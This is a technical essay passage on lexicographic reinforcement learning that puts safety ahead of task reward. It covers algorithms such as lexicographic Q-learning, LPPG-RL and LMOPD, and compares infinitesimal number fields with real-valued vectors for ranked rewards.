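A learner can still have a separate guarantee for each level. If its average regret after T steps is r₁ω + r₂, it can drive the real numbers r₁ and r₂ towards zero, although the total stays infinite as long as r₁ is positive. In that case the regret converges coefficientwise but not in the order topology. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) proves a bound for each of several ranked rewards in a bandit, a learning problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses an action but has no states to move between. In 2025, Xue and others proved regret guarantees for a class of MDPs with ranked rewards, as Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) note in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*. These results provide some of the analysis that the commenter asked for,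 but they use vectors and treat a small loss of safety as small.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post argues that if two options look equally safe, an agent should do more research instead of choosing based on a less important outcome. The robot would then keep testing routes, as it kept checking the depot door, and never deliver anything. The post's author replies that the time is better spent on other decisions with larger measurable effects on the most serious harms, but the robot would still spend all its time on safety.

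### Lexicographic Q-learning

Skalse and colleagues use a tolerance τ in an algorithm that extends Q-learning, a method for learning Q-values without a model of the environment. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate for the chosen action part of the way towards the observed reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. The lexicographic version keeps a separate table of real numbers for each reward, so it uses vectors. At each step, it does the following:

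1. Keep the actions whose estimated safety value is within τ of the best.
2. Among these, keep the actions within τ of the best at the next level, and continue through all the levels.
3. Choose one of the remaining actions at random. With a small probability that shrinks over time, choose from all the actions instead, in order to explore.
4. Update every table. For each level, the highest estimate in the next state covers only actions that the higher levels would keep.

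Suppose three actions have estimated safety values of −0.0100, −0.0102 and −0.0200, and task values of 1, 10 and 20. With τ = 0.001, the algorithm keeps the first two and chooses the second. With τ = 0, which gives Gabor and colleagues' 1998 algorithm, it chooses the first. With τ = 0.02, it chooses the third, which has twice the estimated risk of the first.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite MDP with bounded rewards, given suitable learning rates and either discounting or guaranteed termination. The tolerance must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the true Q-values of any two actions. This condition makes sense only if it refers to the smallest nonzero difference. An exact tie would make the smallest difference zero, so the literal condition rules out ties, and without ties the task level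 would never affect the choice of action.

The learner doesn't know this difference either. Skalse and colleagues call the condition quite strong and acknowledge that there is generally no way to determine the upper limit in advance. In the fifty-state chain used earlier to test finite penalties, τ would have to be below about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

For an arbitrary positive τ, they prove the weaker result that, in the limit, the learned policy falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most τ/(1 − γ) at each of the top two levels. At the safety level, this matches the earlier bound for slack, with τ as the allowance per action. They also let the tolerance vary, for instance as a fixed fraction of the best estimate, which helps if the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards. But if the safest actions carry no risk, the tolerance then shrinks towards zero along with the estimates, so it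 may not cover the sampling error.

### Policy gradients with adjustable weights

A policy-gradient method represents the policy with adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network, and moves them in the direction that raises the expected return. In the version by Skalse and colleagues, the agent first maximises safety. It then maximises the task return while keeping safety within a small tolerance of the value already reached.

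A Lagrange multiplier enforces this constraint. It is a weight on safety that rises while safety is below the limit and falls while safety is above it. Each update follows the gradient of an ordinary weighted sum, but the algorithm adjusts the weight during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose λ. All levels train at the same time, but the lower ones use much smaller learning rates, so the higher ones have almost settled before the lower ones change much.

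The guarantee depends on the underlying method. If that method finds a local optimum for a single reward, its lexicographic version finds a local lexicographic optimum, where small changes to the parameters bring almost no improvement in safety. A larger change might still lead to a much safer policy. For a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, Skalse and colleagues prove convergence to a global optimum up to some error. The proof assumes two-layer neural networks, and the error disappears only as their width grows without limit.

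### Tests on safety costs

In their first experiment, Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with four actions and 256 or 512 states, using 30 MDPs per trial. The number of episodes the algorithms needed grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards.

They then compared three lexicographic learners, LDQN, LA2C and LPPO, with three algorithms for constrained problems, RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC. LDQN is the value-based algorithm with a neural network in place of the tables, and LA2C and LPPO are policy-gradient algorithms. They ran each algorithm ten times in each environment.

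| Environment | Source of cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Leaving a safe region | All except VaR_AC were quite safe. LDQN earned the most reward of the safer ones, while LA2C and LPPO cut costs more but earned less. |
| Crossing a grid, with a 10% chance of a random move at each step | Entering unsafe squares | LDQN was the safest but earned nothing. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC and earned the most. |
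| Driving through a busy intersection, for a reward of 10 | 1 per collision | All had about the same cost as a random agent, but still increased their reward. |

LDQN's failure on the grid is what one would expect if tiny differences in estimated risk decided everything, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Skalse and colleagues say that the lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully" at the intersection because they improve the second objective when the first is too hard. This is less reassuring when the first objective is safety, because the cars got better at reaching their destination while having about as many collisions as a random driver. A designer who puts safety first would probably prefer a car that refuses to enter the intersection.

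Skalse and colleagues promise a safe policy only at the end of training. Their convergence theorem for the value-based algorithm requires the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones. The agent therefore has to train in a simulator or with some other protection. They claim an advantage over constrained methods because the designer needn't know beforehand how much safety is achievable.

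### Projecting gradients in LPPG-RL

In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods for using thresholds that need repeated tuning to the scale of the rewards. Their algorithm calculates a separate gradient for each priority level, again using vectors of real numbers. It then looks for an update that, to a first approximation, doesn't lower any level's return.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, with a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a task gradient of (−3, 4). Following the task gradient would lower the first parameter and reduce safety. The dot product of the two gradients, 1 × (−3) + 0 × 4 = −3, shows this conflict because it is negative. The algorithm replaces the task gradient with the nearest direction that doesn't conflict with safety, which is (0, 4). If the task gradient were (3, 4), the algorithm would leave it unchanged.

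With more levels, removing one conflict can create another. Qiu and colleagues therefore use Dykstra's projection algorithm. It cycles through the levels, keeping track of earlier corrections, until it reaches the nearest permitted direction. In a test with one goal, the algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds per update, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver. With 100 goals, both took about three seconds.

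An update of (0, 4) protects safety but doesn't improve it. If the agent only used such updates, it could get stuck with poor safety. So before each update, the algorithm picks a random number N, considers only the top N priority levels, and tries to improve level N. If no useful direction exists, it reduces N by one and tries again. Qiu and colleagues call this Subproblem Exploration.

The protection holds only to first order. Suppose safety is −(x² + y²) and the current parameters are (1, 0). The safety gradient is (−2, 0), so a step in the direction (0, 1) appears harmless, but a step of 0.1 in that direction lowers safety from −1 to −1.01. For a smooth objective with gradient g, a step in direction d is certain to be harmless if its size is at most 2g·d/(L‖d‖²), where L is an upper bound on the curvature. The convergence theorem in *LPPG-RL* uses a bound of this form. After a projection,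 however, g·d is often exactly zero, and then the bound allows no step.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on an agent that moves around a two-dimensional map. Its priorities are to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and then reach one goal or two goals in order of importance. They compared it with LPPO and with LPA, the projection algorithm by Tercan and Prabhu. These are the average returns over ten runs of a million steps, with an asterisk where they judged that the agent had failed at that level:

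| Task | Method | Stay on map | Avoid obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | LPA | 100 | −19* | 714 | – |
| One goal | LPPO | 100 | −20* | 740 | – |
| One goal | LPPG without Subproblem Exploration | 100 | −12* | 704 | – |
| One goal | LPPG | 98 | 0 | 427 | – |
| Two goals | LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246* |
| Two goals | LPPO | 100 | −10* | 753 | 382* |
| Two goals | LPPG without Subproblem Exploration | 98 | 0 | 199* | 604 |
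| Two goals | LPPG | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

LPPG is the only method that succeeds at every level, and it also does so when the two goals swap priority. Without Subproblem Exploration, the agent prefers the less important goal.

However, a strict lexicographic comparison of these averages would put LPPG last in both tasks, because it scores 98 and 96 at the top level. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to leftover exploration noise and judge each level by whether the agent completed it. This is reasonable, but it means even the evaluation of a strict-priority learner ignores small differences at the top level. The tests also use only a simple map, so they don't show how the method would perform in a complex environment.

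### Ranked rewards in language-model training

Jang and colleagues apply a priority order to a language model with about 30 billion parameters. Its objectives are correct answers to mathematics problems, good reasoning and short responses, so the experiment tests strict priority but not safety. Their method, LMOPD, starts with several specialist models, each trained for one or more of the objectives. A student model then learns from the specialists as follows:

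1. The student writes several answers to each problem, and the training program scores them on every objective.
2. The program checks each answer's scores in order of priority. An objective with a fixed maximum score fails if the answer scores below it, and a continuous one fails if the answer scores below the average for that problem.
3. The specialist for the first failed objective corrects the answer, by giving its own probabilities for each next word or word fragment. If nothing fails, the student learns nothing from that answer.
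4. The program removes any part of the correction that opposes a specialist with higher priority.

The scores and corrections are vectors of real numbers, and the last step resembles the projection in LPPG-RL. Lower objectives can matter without exact ties, because an answer needs only an average score to pass a continuous objective. But if half the answers passed each of four objectives independently, only one in 16 would reach the fifth. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict ordering can leave the later specialists with too little to learn from.

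They tested the student on three mathematics competitions, with 50 answers per problem. In this table for four specialists and five objectives, 0 is the original model's score and 100 is the score of the best specialist for that objective:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 91 | 89 | −7 | −2 | 28 |
| LMOPD without step 4 | 54 | 70 | −18 | 4 | 40 |
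| Random choice of specialist, without step 4 | −54 | −2 | −40 | 54 | 76 |
| Other rewards count only if the answer is correct | 57 | 56 | 3 | 31 | 25 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | −373 | −265 | −162 | 95 | 182 |
| Weighted sum, accuracy weighted 25 times | −26 | 6 | −36 | 36 | 46 |

With equal weights, the model gained reward by shortening its answers from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens on average, while its accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. A weight of 25 on accuracy brought it back up to 70.0%. LMOPD reached 74.8%, only about 1.4 percentage points above the best alternative in the table. Its accuracy score of 91 has a reported uncertainty of ±15, which covers only the sampling of answers because the four-specialist version was trained only once. Jang and colleagues describe LMOPD as a local heuristic that does not guarantee lexicographic optimality.

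Some rewards described as lexicographic don't enforce a strict order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write scientific ideas, and combines their results on five primary and four secondary criteria into one real number. If an idea passes at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary passes. Otherwise, it is the total number of passes. An idea that passes three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7, while one that passes all five primary criteria earns 5. Awarding five points per primary pass and one per secondary pass would rank individual ideas strictly. But training maximises the average reward, so it could still favour a slightly lower chance of a primary pass in exchange for more secondary passes.

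### Infinitesimal rewards in a deep learner

None of these methods uses infinitesimals, and the Pisa coursework provides little evidence that infinitesimals would help. Neural networks store their weights as ordinary floating-point numbers. To train one on a reward such as 10ε − 0.01, a programmer would have to replace those weights with numbers that have a coefficient for each power of ε.

The larger problem is that the task reward would hardly affect what the agent does. In a policy-gradient learner with a real learning rate, the task reward adds only an infinitesimal amount to the gradient, so after any finite number of updates it has changed the weights only infinitesimally. Many learners also choose actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q. If two equally safe actions have task values of 10ε and 4ε, their probabilities are about 1/2 + 1.5ε and 1/2 − 1.5ε, so the agent would choose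 the worse action almost exactly half the time.

A learner that always takes the action with the highest Q-value doesn't have this difficulty, because even an infinitesimal advantage breaks an exact tie. But its safety estimates contain errors, so it needs a tolerance that applies only to the finite part. The policy-gradient learner needs a much larger learning rate for the infinitesimal part. Both learners therefore have to separate the coefficients and treat them differently, as the vector methods already do. Giving the network one ordinary output for each level is simpler, and Qiu and colleagues estimate their values this way.

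## What a number field adds to lexicographic vectors

If a finite MDP has real transition probabilities and a real discount factor, lexicographic vectors of real numbers give all the same value comparisons and optimal policies as rewards from any ordered field. A field adds something only when an algorithm multiplies or divides two quantities that each have infinite or infinitesimal parts.

### The reduction to vectors

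Take a finite MDP whose rewards come from an ordered field containing the real numbers, and let L be the set of all sums of these rewards with real weights. Evaluating a policy multiplies the rewards by a real matrix, so every value and Q-value is in L. The dimension d of L is at most the number of different nonzero rewards.

The field's order on L has two properties. If x > y, then x + z > y + z for every z in L, and cx > cy for every positive real number c. Khovanskii (2022), in *Total order compatible with addition on commutative semigroups*, proves that every such order on a finite-dimensional real vector space is lexicographic. This means we can give each element d real coordinates and compare two elements by the first coordinate in which they differ. (Hausner had already studied such spaces two years before his theorem about utilities, in Hausner and Wendel (1952), *Ordered vector spaces*.)

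Khovanskii's proof is geometric. The positive elements form a convex set that doesn't contain zero, so some hyperplane through zero has all of them on one side or on the hyperplane itself. The distance from this hyperplane gives the first coordinate, and the argument repeats inside the hyperplane. Another proof also shows how to find the coordinates:

1. Choose a positive element e at the highest level in L. There is a highest level because elements at different levels are linearly independent, so L has at most d levels.
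2. For any x in L, consider the real numbers t with te ≤ x, and let the first coordinate of x be their least upper bound, t*. The remainder x − t*e is then smaller in size than every positive real multiple of e, so it is zero or belongs to a lower level.
3. If two elements have different first coordinates, the one with the higher coordinate is greater. If their first coordinates are equal, their difference lies in the subspace where that coordinate is zero. This subspace has dimension d − 1, so we repeat the procedure there.

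For example, suppose the rewards are 2ω, ω + √ω and 3. With e = ω, their first coordinates are 2, 1 and 0. The subspace with first coordinate zero contains √ω and 3, which lie at different levels and so need separate coordinates. The full vectors are (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3).

The last step of the reduction replaces every reward with its vector. The coordinates are linear, so the equation V = r + γPV also holds for the vectors. Each policy's vector value is therefore the vector of its original value, and the values keep their order. An action is then optimal in one version exactly when it is optimal in the other.

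The vectors depend only on the rewards, so they work for every MDP that uses those rewards, whatever its transition probabilities. A finite penalty weight doesn't work for all of these MDPs, because it has to be larger when the differences in risk are smaller. If the task rewards are real, the choice of infinite penalty makes no difference, since penalties of √ω, ω and ω² all become the vector (−1, 0). Even surreal rewards, which Alexander considers the most promising, reduce to d real numbers each in a finite MDP.

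Vectors are slightly more convenient for policies whose actions depend on the whole history. The return of such a policy is an infinite discounted sum, which usually doesn't converge in the field's order topology. With vectors, each coordinate of the return is an ordinary convergent series of real numbers.

### Infinitely many levels

With infinitely many different rewards, L may have infinite dimension. A theorem Hans Hahn published in 1907 covers this case. It applies to any ordered abelian group, which is a set with addition, subtraction and a compatible order. The theorem represents each element as a list of real numbers, one for each level, and compares these lists lexicographically. Every nonempty set of levels where a list has nonzero entries has a highest member, so two different lists always have a first difference. The Lean community's *Hahn embedding theorem* includes a version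 of the proof that the proof-checking program Lean has verified.

The owner who values each repetition of an event infinitely more than all earlier ones needs such lists. A run of three events has utility 1 + ω + ω², which is a list with 1 at three levels and 0 at all others. The utility of any finite run has only finitely many nonzero entries, so a computer can store it.

Other lists may be impossible to store. In the hyperreals, ω^q belongs to a different level for every real number q, so there are uncountably many levels. Hahn's theorem guarantees that the lists exist but doesn't give a practical way to calculate them. It also covers only addition and order, not products.

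### Operations that need more than vectors

The Bellman equation with real probabilities and a real discount factor requires only addition, multiplication by real numbers and comparison. Other calculations require more:

| Calculation | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal probability times infinite penalty | εω = 1 | Products |
| Updating beliefs after an event of infinitesimal probability | ε/(ε + ε²) | Quotients |
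| Break-even risk | 3/(4 + ω) | Quotients |
| Variance of a return | 0.0099ω² | Products |
| Dividing by a standard deviation or the length of a gradient | (ω − 3)/√((ω − 3)² + 16) | Products, quotients and square roots |
| Softmax | e^(10 − 0.01ω) | An exponential function |

Infinitesimal discount rates also require products, as the earlier results on discounting showed.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

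Suppose the delivery robot can take a fifth route with a task reward of 4.5 and an injury risk of ε. With a penalty of ω, this route scores 4.5 − εω = 3.5, so the robot prefers route C, which is safe and scores 4. If the fifth route's task reward is 6 instead, it scores 5 and the robot takes it. Safety no longer has strict priority, because one unit of task reward exactly offsets each ε of risk.

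Vectors with real probabilities can't express this trade-off. The robot takes the fifth route for any task reward above 4 if the designer enters the risk as zero, but refuses it even for a reward of a million if the risk is any positive real number. With infinitesimals, the break-even reward is 5.

This is a defect if the designer wants safety to have strict priority, though it could be an advantage for other goals. With strict priority, a penalty of ω² would be needed to make a risk of ε outweigh every finite task reward. Alexander suggests in a footnote that non-Archimedean probabilities might help reinforcement learning with random environments. But the designer would then set the exchange rate between safety and task reward by choosing which risks are infinitesimal and of what order.

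Game theory provides a better reason for infinitesimal probabilities. Hammond argues that they should come from a field because we add the probabilities of exclusive events, multiply probabilities to combine successive lotteries, and divide them to update beliefs. One of Hammond's examples shows why ordinary conditional probabilities aren't enough. A first chance event leads to a second with probability 1 and to outcome c with probability 0. The second leads to outcome a with probability 1 and to outcome b with probability 0. If we learn that a didn't happen, these numbers don't determine whether b or c is more likely.

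Replacing the zeros with infinitesimals settles this. If both become ε, outcome c has probability ε and b has probability (1 − ε)ε, so the probability of c given that a didn't happen is 1/(2 − ε), or about one half. If the second zero becomes ε² instead, that conditional probability is close to 1.

Even with a number field, the final choice between options can be lexicographic. Hammond shows that if utilities are real and probabilities are power series in ε, comparing expected utilities means comparing their real coefficients in order. Suppose one bet pays 3 with probability 1 − ε and 10 with probability ε, and another pays 3 and 7 with the same probabilities. Their expected utilities are 3 + 7ε and 3 + 4ε, which we can compare as the vectors (3, 7) and (3, 4). The field matters for calculating the probabilities, but not for this comparison.

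Vectors can also handle infinitesimal probabilities if we represent those probabilities as matrices and multiply the vectors by them. Multiplying −ω by ε gives −1, so the matrix for ε must turn (−1, 0) into (0, −1). The matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) does this. Hammond mentions that LaValle and Fishburn studied such "matrix" probabilities in 1996.

In a finite MDP, the vectors can still have a fixed length. Suppose there are n states, γ is real and below 1, each reward has the form a − bω, and each transition probability has the form p + qε. By Cramer's rule, ε times any deterministic policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in ε of degree at most n. Two different values must therefore differ in one of their first 2n + 1 coefficients, starting with that of ω, so vectors with 2n + 1 entries are enough to compare them. But a program has to multiply these vectors as truncated series,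 which is field arithmetic in a different notation.

### Variances and normalisation

Some common calculations are possible in a number field but undermine the priority on safety. Suppose a designer discourages gambling by subtracting k times the variance of the return from its expected value. If every trip earns a reward of 10 and carries a probability p of an injury with reward −ω, the variance is p(1 − p)ω². This is 0.0099ω² for a 1% risk but only 0.000999ω² for a 99.9% risk. Because ω² outweighs every real multiple of ω, the robot prefers the 99.9% risk for every positive real k.

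A large finite penalty has the same effect. With k = 0.01, the robot prefers the near-certain injury once the penalty exceeds about 11,111. With vectors, the designer can subtract only the task reward's variance, and only at the task level, so safety keeps its priority.

Normalisation causes a different problem. Many policy-gradient programs collect a batch of runs, subtract the average return and divide by the standard deviation. If 100 runs each earn 10 and an injury in one of them subtracts ω, the average return is 10 − 0.01ω and the standard deviation is about 0.0995ω. Dividing cancels ω, so the run with the injury scores about −9.95 and the others score about 0.10.

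If a batch has no injuries and half its runs earn 10 and half earn 4, the standard deviation is 3 and the normalised scores are 1 and −1. An injury in the other batch therefore has only about ten times the weight of a below-average delivery in this one. Dividing by the standard deviation has made the program's infinite penalty finite.

Dividing a gradient by its length has a similar effect. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−3, 4). With an infinite weight on safety, the total gradient is (ω − 3, 4), and dividing it by its length gives

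(1 − 8ε² − …, 4ε + 12ε² + …)

The finite part is (1, 0), the safety gradient. If the safety gradient is zero, the same calculation gives (−0.6, 0.8), the task gradient divided by its length. A program that uses vectors gets both results, up to infinitesimals, by normalising the first gradient that isn't zero. In either case, an update for the task can be as large as an update for safety, so a later task update can undo earlier progress on safety. The learning methods that project gradients or adjust weights during training deal with this conflict explicitly.

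### Softmax policies

A softmax policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so every action has some chance of being chosen, which helps a learner explore. Suppose route B is closed and the other routes keep their values of 10 − 0.01ω for A, 4 for C and 1 for D.

In the hyperreals, e^(10 − 0.01ω) is the number that the sequence e^9.99, e^9.98, e^9.97, … defines. It is a positive infinitesimal, so the probabilities are:

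- A: infinitesimal
- C: about e⁴/(e⁴ + e) = 0.953
- D: about e/(e⁴ + e) = 0.047

Route A's probability is smaller than every power of ε, because e^(−0.01n) eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every k. Multiplying it by the infinite penalty therefore still gives an infinitesimal, so the remaining risk doesn't affect the finite part of the policy's value. A probability of ε would affect it.

Vectors produce the same policy up to infinitesimals. The robot keeps only the routes with the highest safety value, C and D, and applies an ordinary softmax to their task values of 4 and 1. C gets probability 0.953, D gets 0.047, and A gets exactly zero. The same method works for any values of the form a − bω, because a difference in b makes one exponential infinitely larger than the other.

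The hyperreal calculation can't be done in the Levi-Civita field. The usual series for e^(−0.01ω) is 1 − 0.01ω + 0.00005ω² − …, which contains every power of ω. Each number in the Levi-Civita field has a highest power of ω, so this series doesn't define a number in the field. The series also doesn't converge in the order topology, since its terms keep getting larger in magnitude.

No other definition of the exponential would work either. Suppose a function f on the Levi-Civita field preserves the order, turns sums into products and satisfies f(1) = e. For every natural number n, f(ω) must exceed f(n) = eⁿ, so f(ω) is infinite. Likewise, f(ω²) must exceed f(nω) = f(ω)ⁿ for every n. But in this field the powers of an infinite number eventually exceed any given number, so f(ω²) can't exist. The same argument applies to the Laurent series.

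*Exponentiation in power series fields* proves more generally that no field of all power series with real coefficients and exponents from a given ordered group has an exponential function, except in the trivial case where the only exponent is zero. The surreal numbers, which don't form a set, do have an exponential function. Kuhlmann and Shelah, in *κ-bounded Exponential-Logarithmic Power Series Fields*, construct further fields with exponential functions by restricting how many terms a series may have.

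Exponentials of finite values cause no difficulty. *A Note on Schanuel's Conjectures for Exponential Logarithmic Power Series Fields* (2012) defines the exponential of a real number plus an infinitesimal as the product of their exponentials. For example, e^(4 + 2ε) = e⁴(1 + 2ε + 2ε² + …). One might therefore try to avoid infinite values by multiplying all the rewards by ε, which doesn't change the best action.

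But this does change a softmax policy. The values become 10ε − 0.01 for A, 4ε for C and ε for D, so the probabilities are about 0.331, 0.334 and 0.334. The robot now takes the risky route about a third of the time and almost ignores the task reward. Infinite penalties and infinitesimal task rewards are therefore equivalent for an agent that always takes the best action, but not for one that uses softmax.

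The difference corresponds to a change of temperature, the number by which softmax policies often divide all values before taking exponentials. Multiplying the rewards by ε is the same as raising the temperature from 1 to ω. No single temperature makes the choice gradual both between different risks and between equally safe actions. At a finite temperature, any difference in safety is decisive, and only the choice between equally safe actions is gradual. At a temperature of ω, the choice between different risks is gradual, but the task reward has only an infinitesimal effect.

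### Reusing algorithms and controlling levels

The main practical argument for a field is that existing algorithms need few changes. A program for policy iteration adds, subtracts, multiplies, divides and compares numbers. If its programming language allows new number types, the same code can work with infinite penalties once someone has implemented these operations for them. This is especially useful if the transition probabilities or the discount factor contain infinitesimals, because the program then has to multiply and divide such numbers anyway.

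But many algorithms need equally few changes to work with vectors. As Tellache and colleagues report, Isermann extended the simplex method to ranked objectives in 1982. The method's reduced cost measures how much the objective would change if a variable entered the solution. For variable j it is

cⱼ − C_B A_B⁻¹ aⱼ

where cⱼ holds the variable's objective coefficients and aⱼ its coefficients in the constraints. C_B and A_B contain the corresponding coefficients of the variables in the current solution. With one objective the result is a single number, and with m objectives it is a vector of m numbers. The constraints contain only real numbers, so the simplex method needs no product of two infinite or infinitesimal quantities. It only has to compare the reduced costs lexicographically.

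Tellache and colleagues extend a standard longest-path method to lexicographic costs and use it to generate new airline schedules as needed while solving the linear program. Some solvers accept ranked objectives directly, but none that they considered gives access to the lexicographic reduced costs their method requires.

The field has a clearer advantage in algorithms that multiply objectives or penalties by each other, such as interior-point methods and methods that put an infinite weight on a squared constraint. Rewriting these algorithms for vectors would mean programming rules for products and quotients, which would recreate field arithmetic. A program that runs in the field still has to check individual coefficients when it rounds numbers or decides whether to stop, so the original code rarely works unchanged.

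Vectors suit existing hardware better because processors and graphics cards already handle arrays of ordinary numbers quickly. Vectors also keep the levels visible, so a designer can plot harm and task reward separately during training, allow a larger error in one than in the other, and see immediately if a calculation mixes them. With a single number type, dividing by a standard deviation can remove an infinite penalty without any error message.

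Vectors also allow a separate discount factor for each level, which multiplication by a single field element can't provide.
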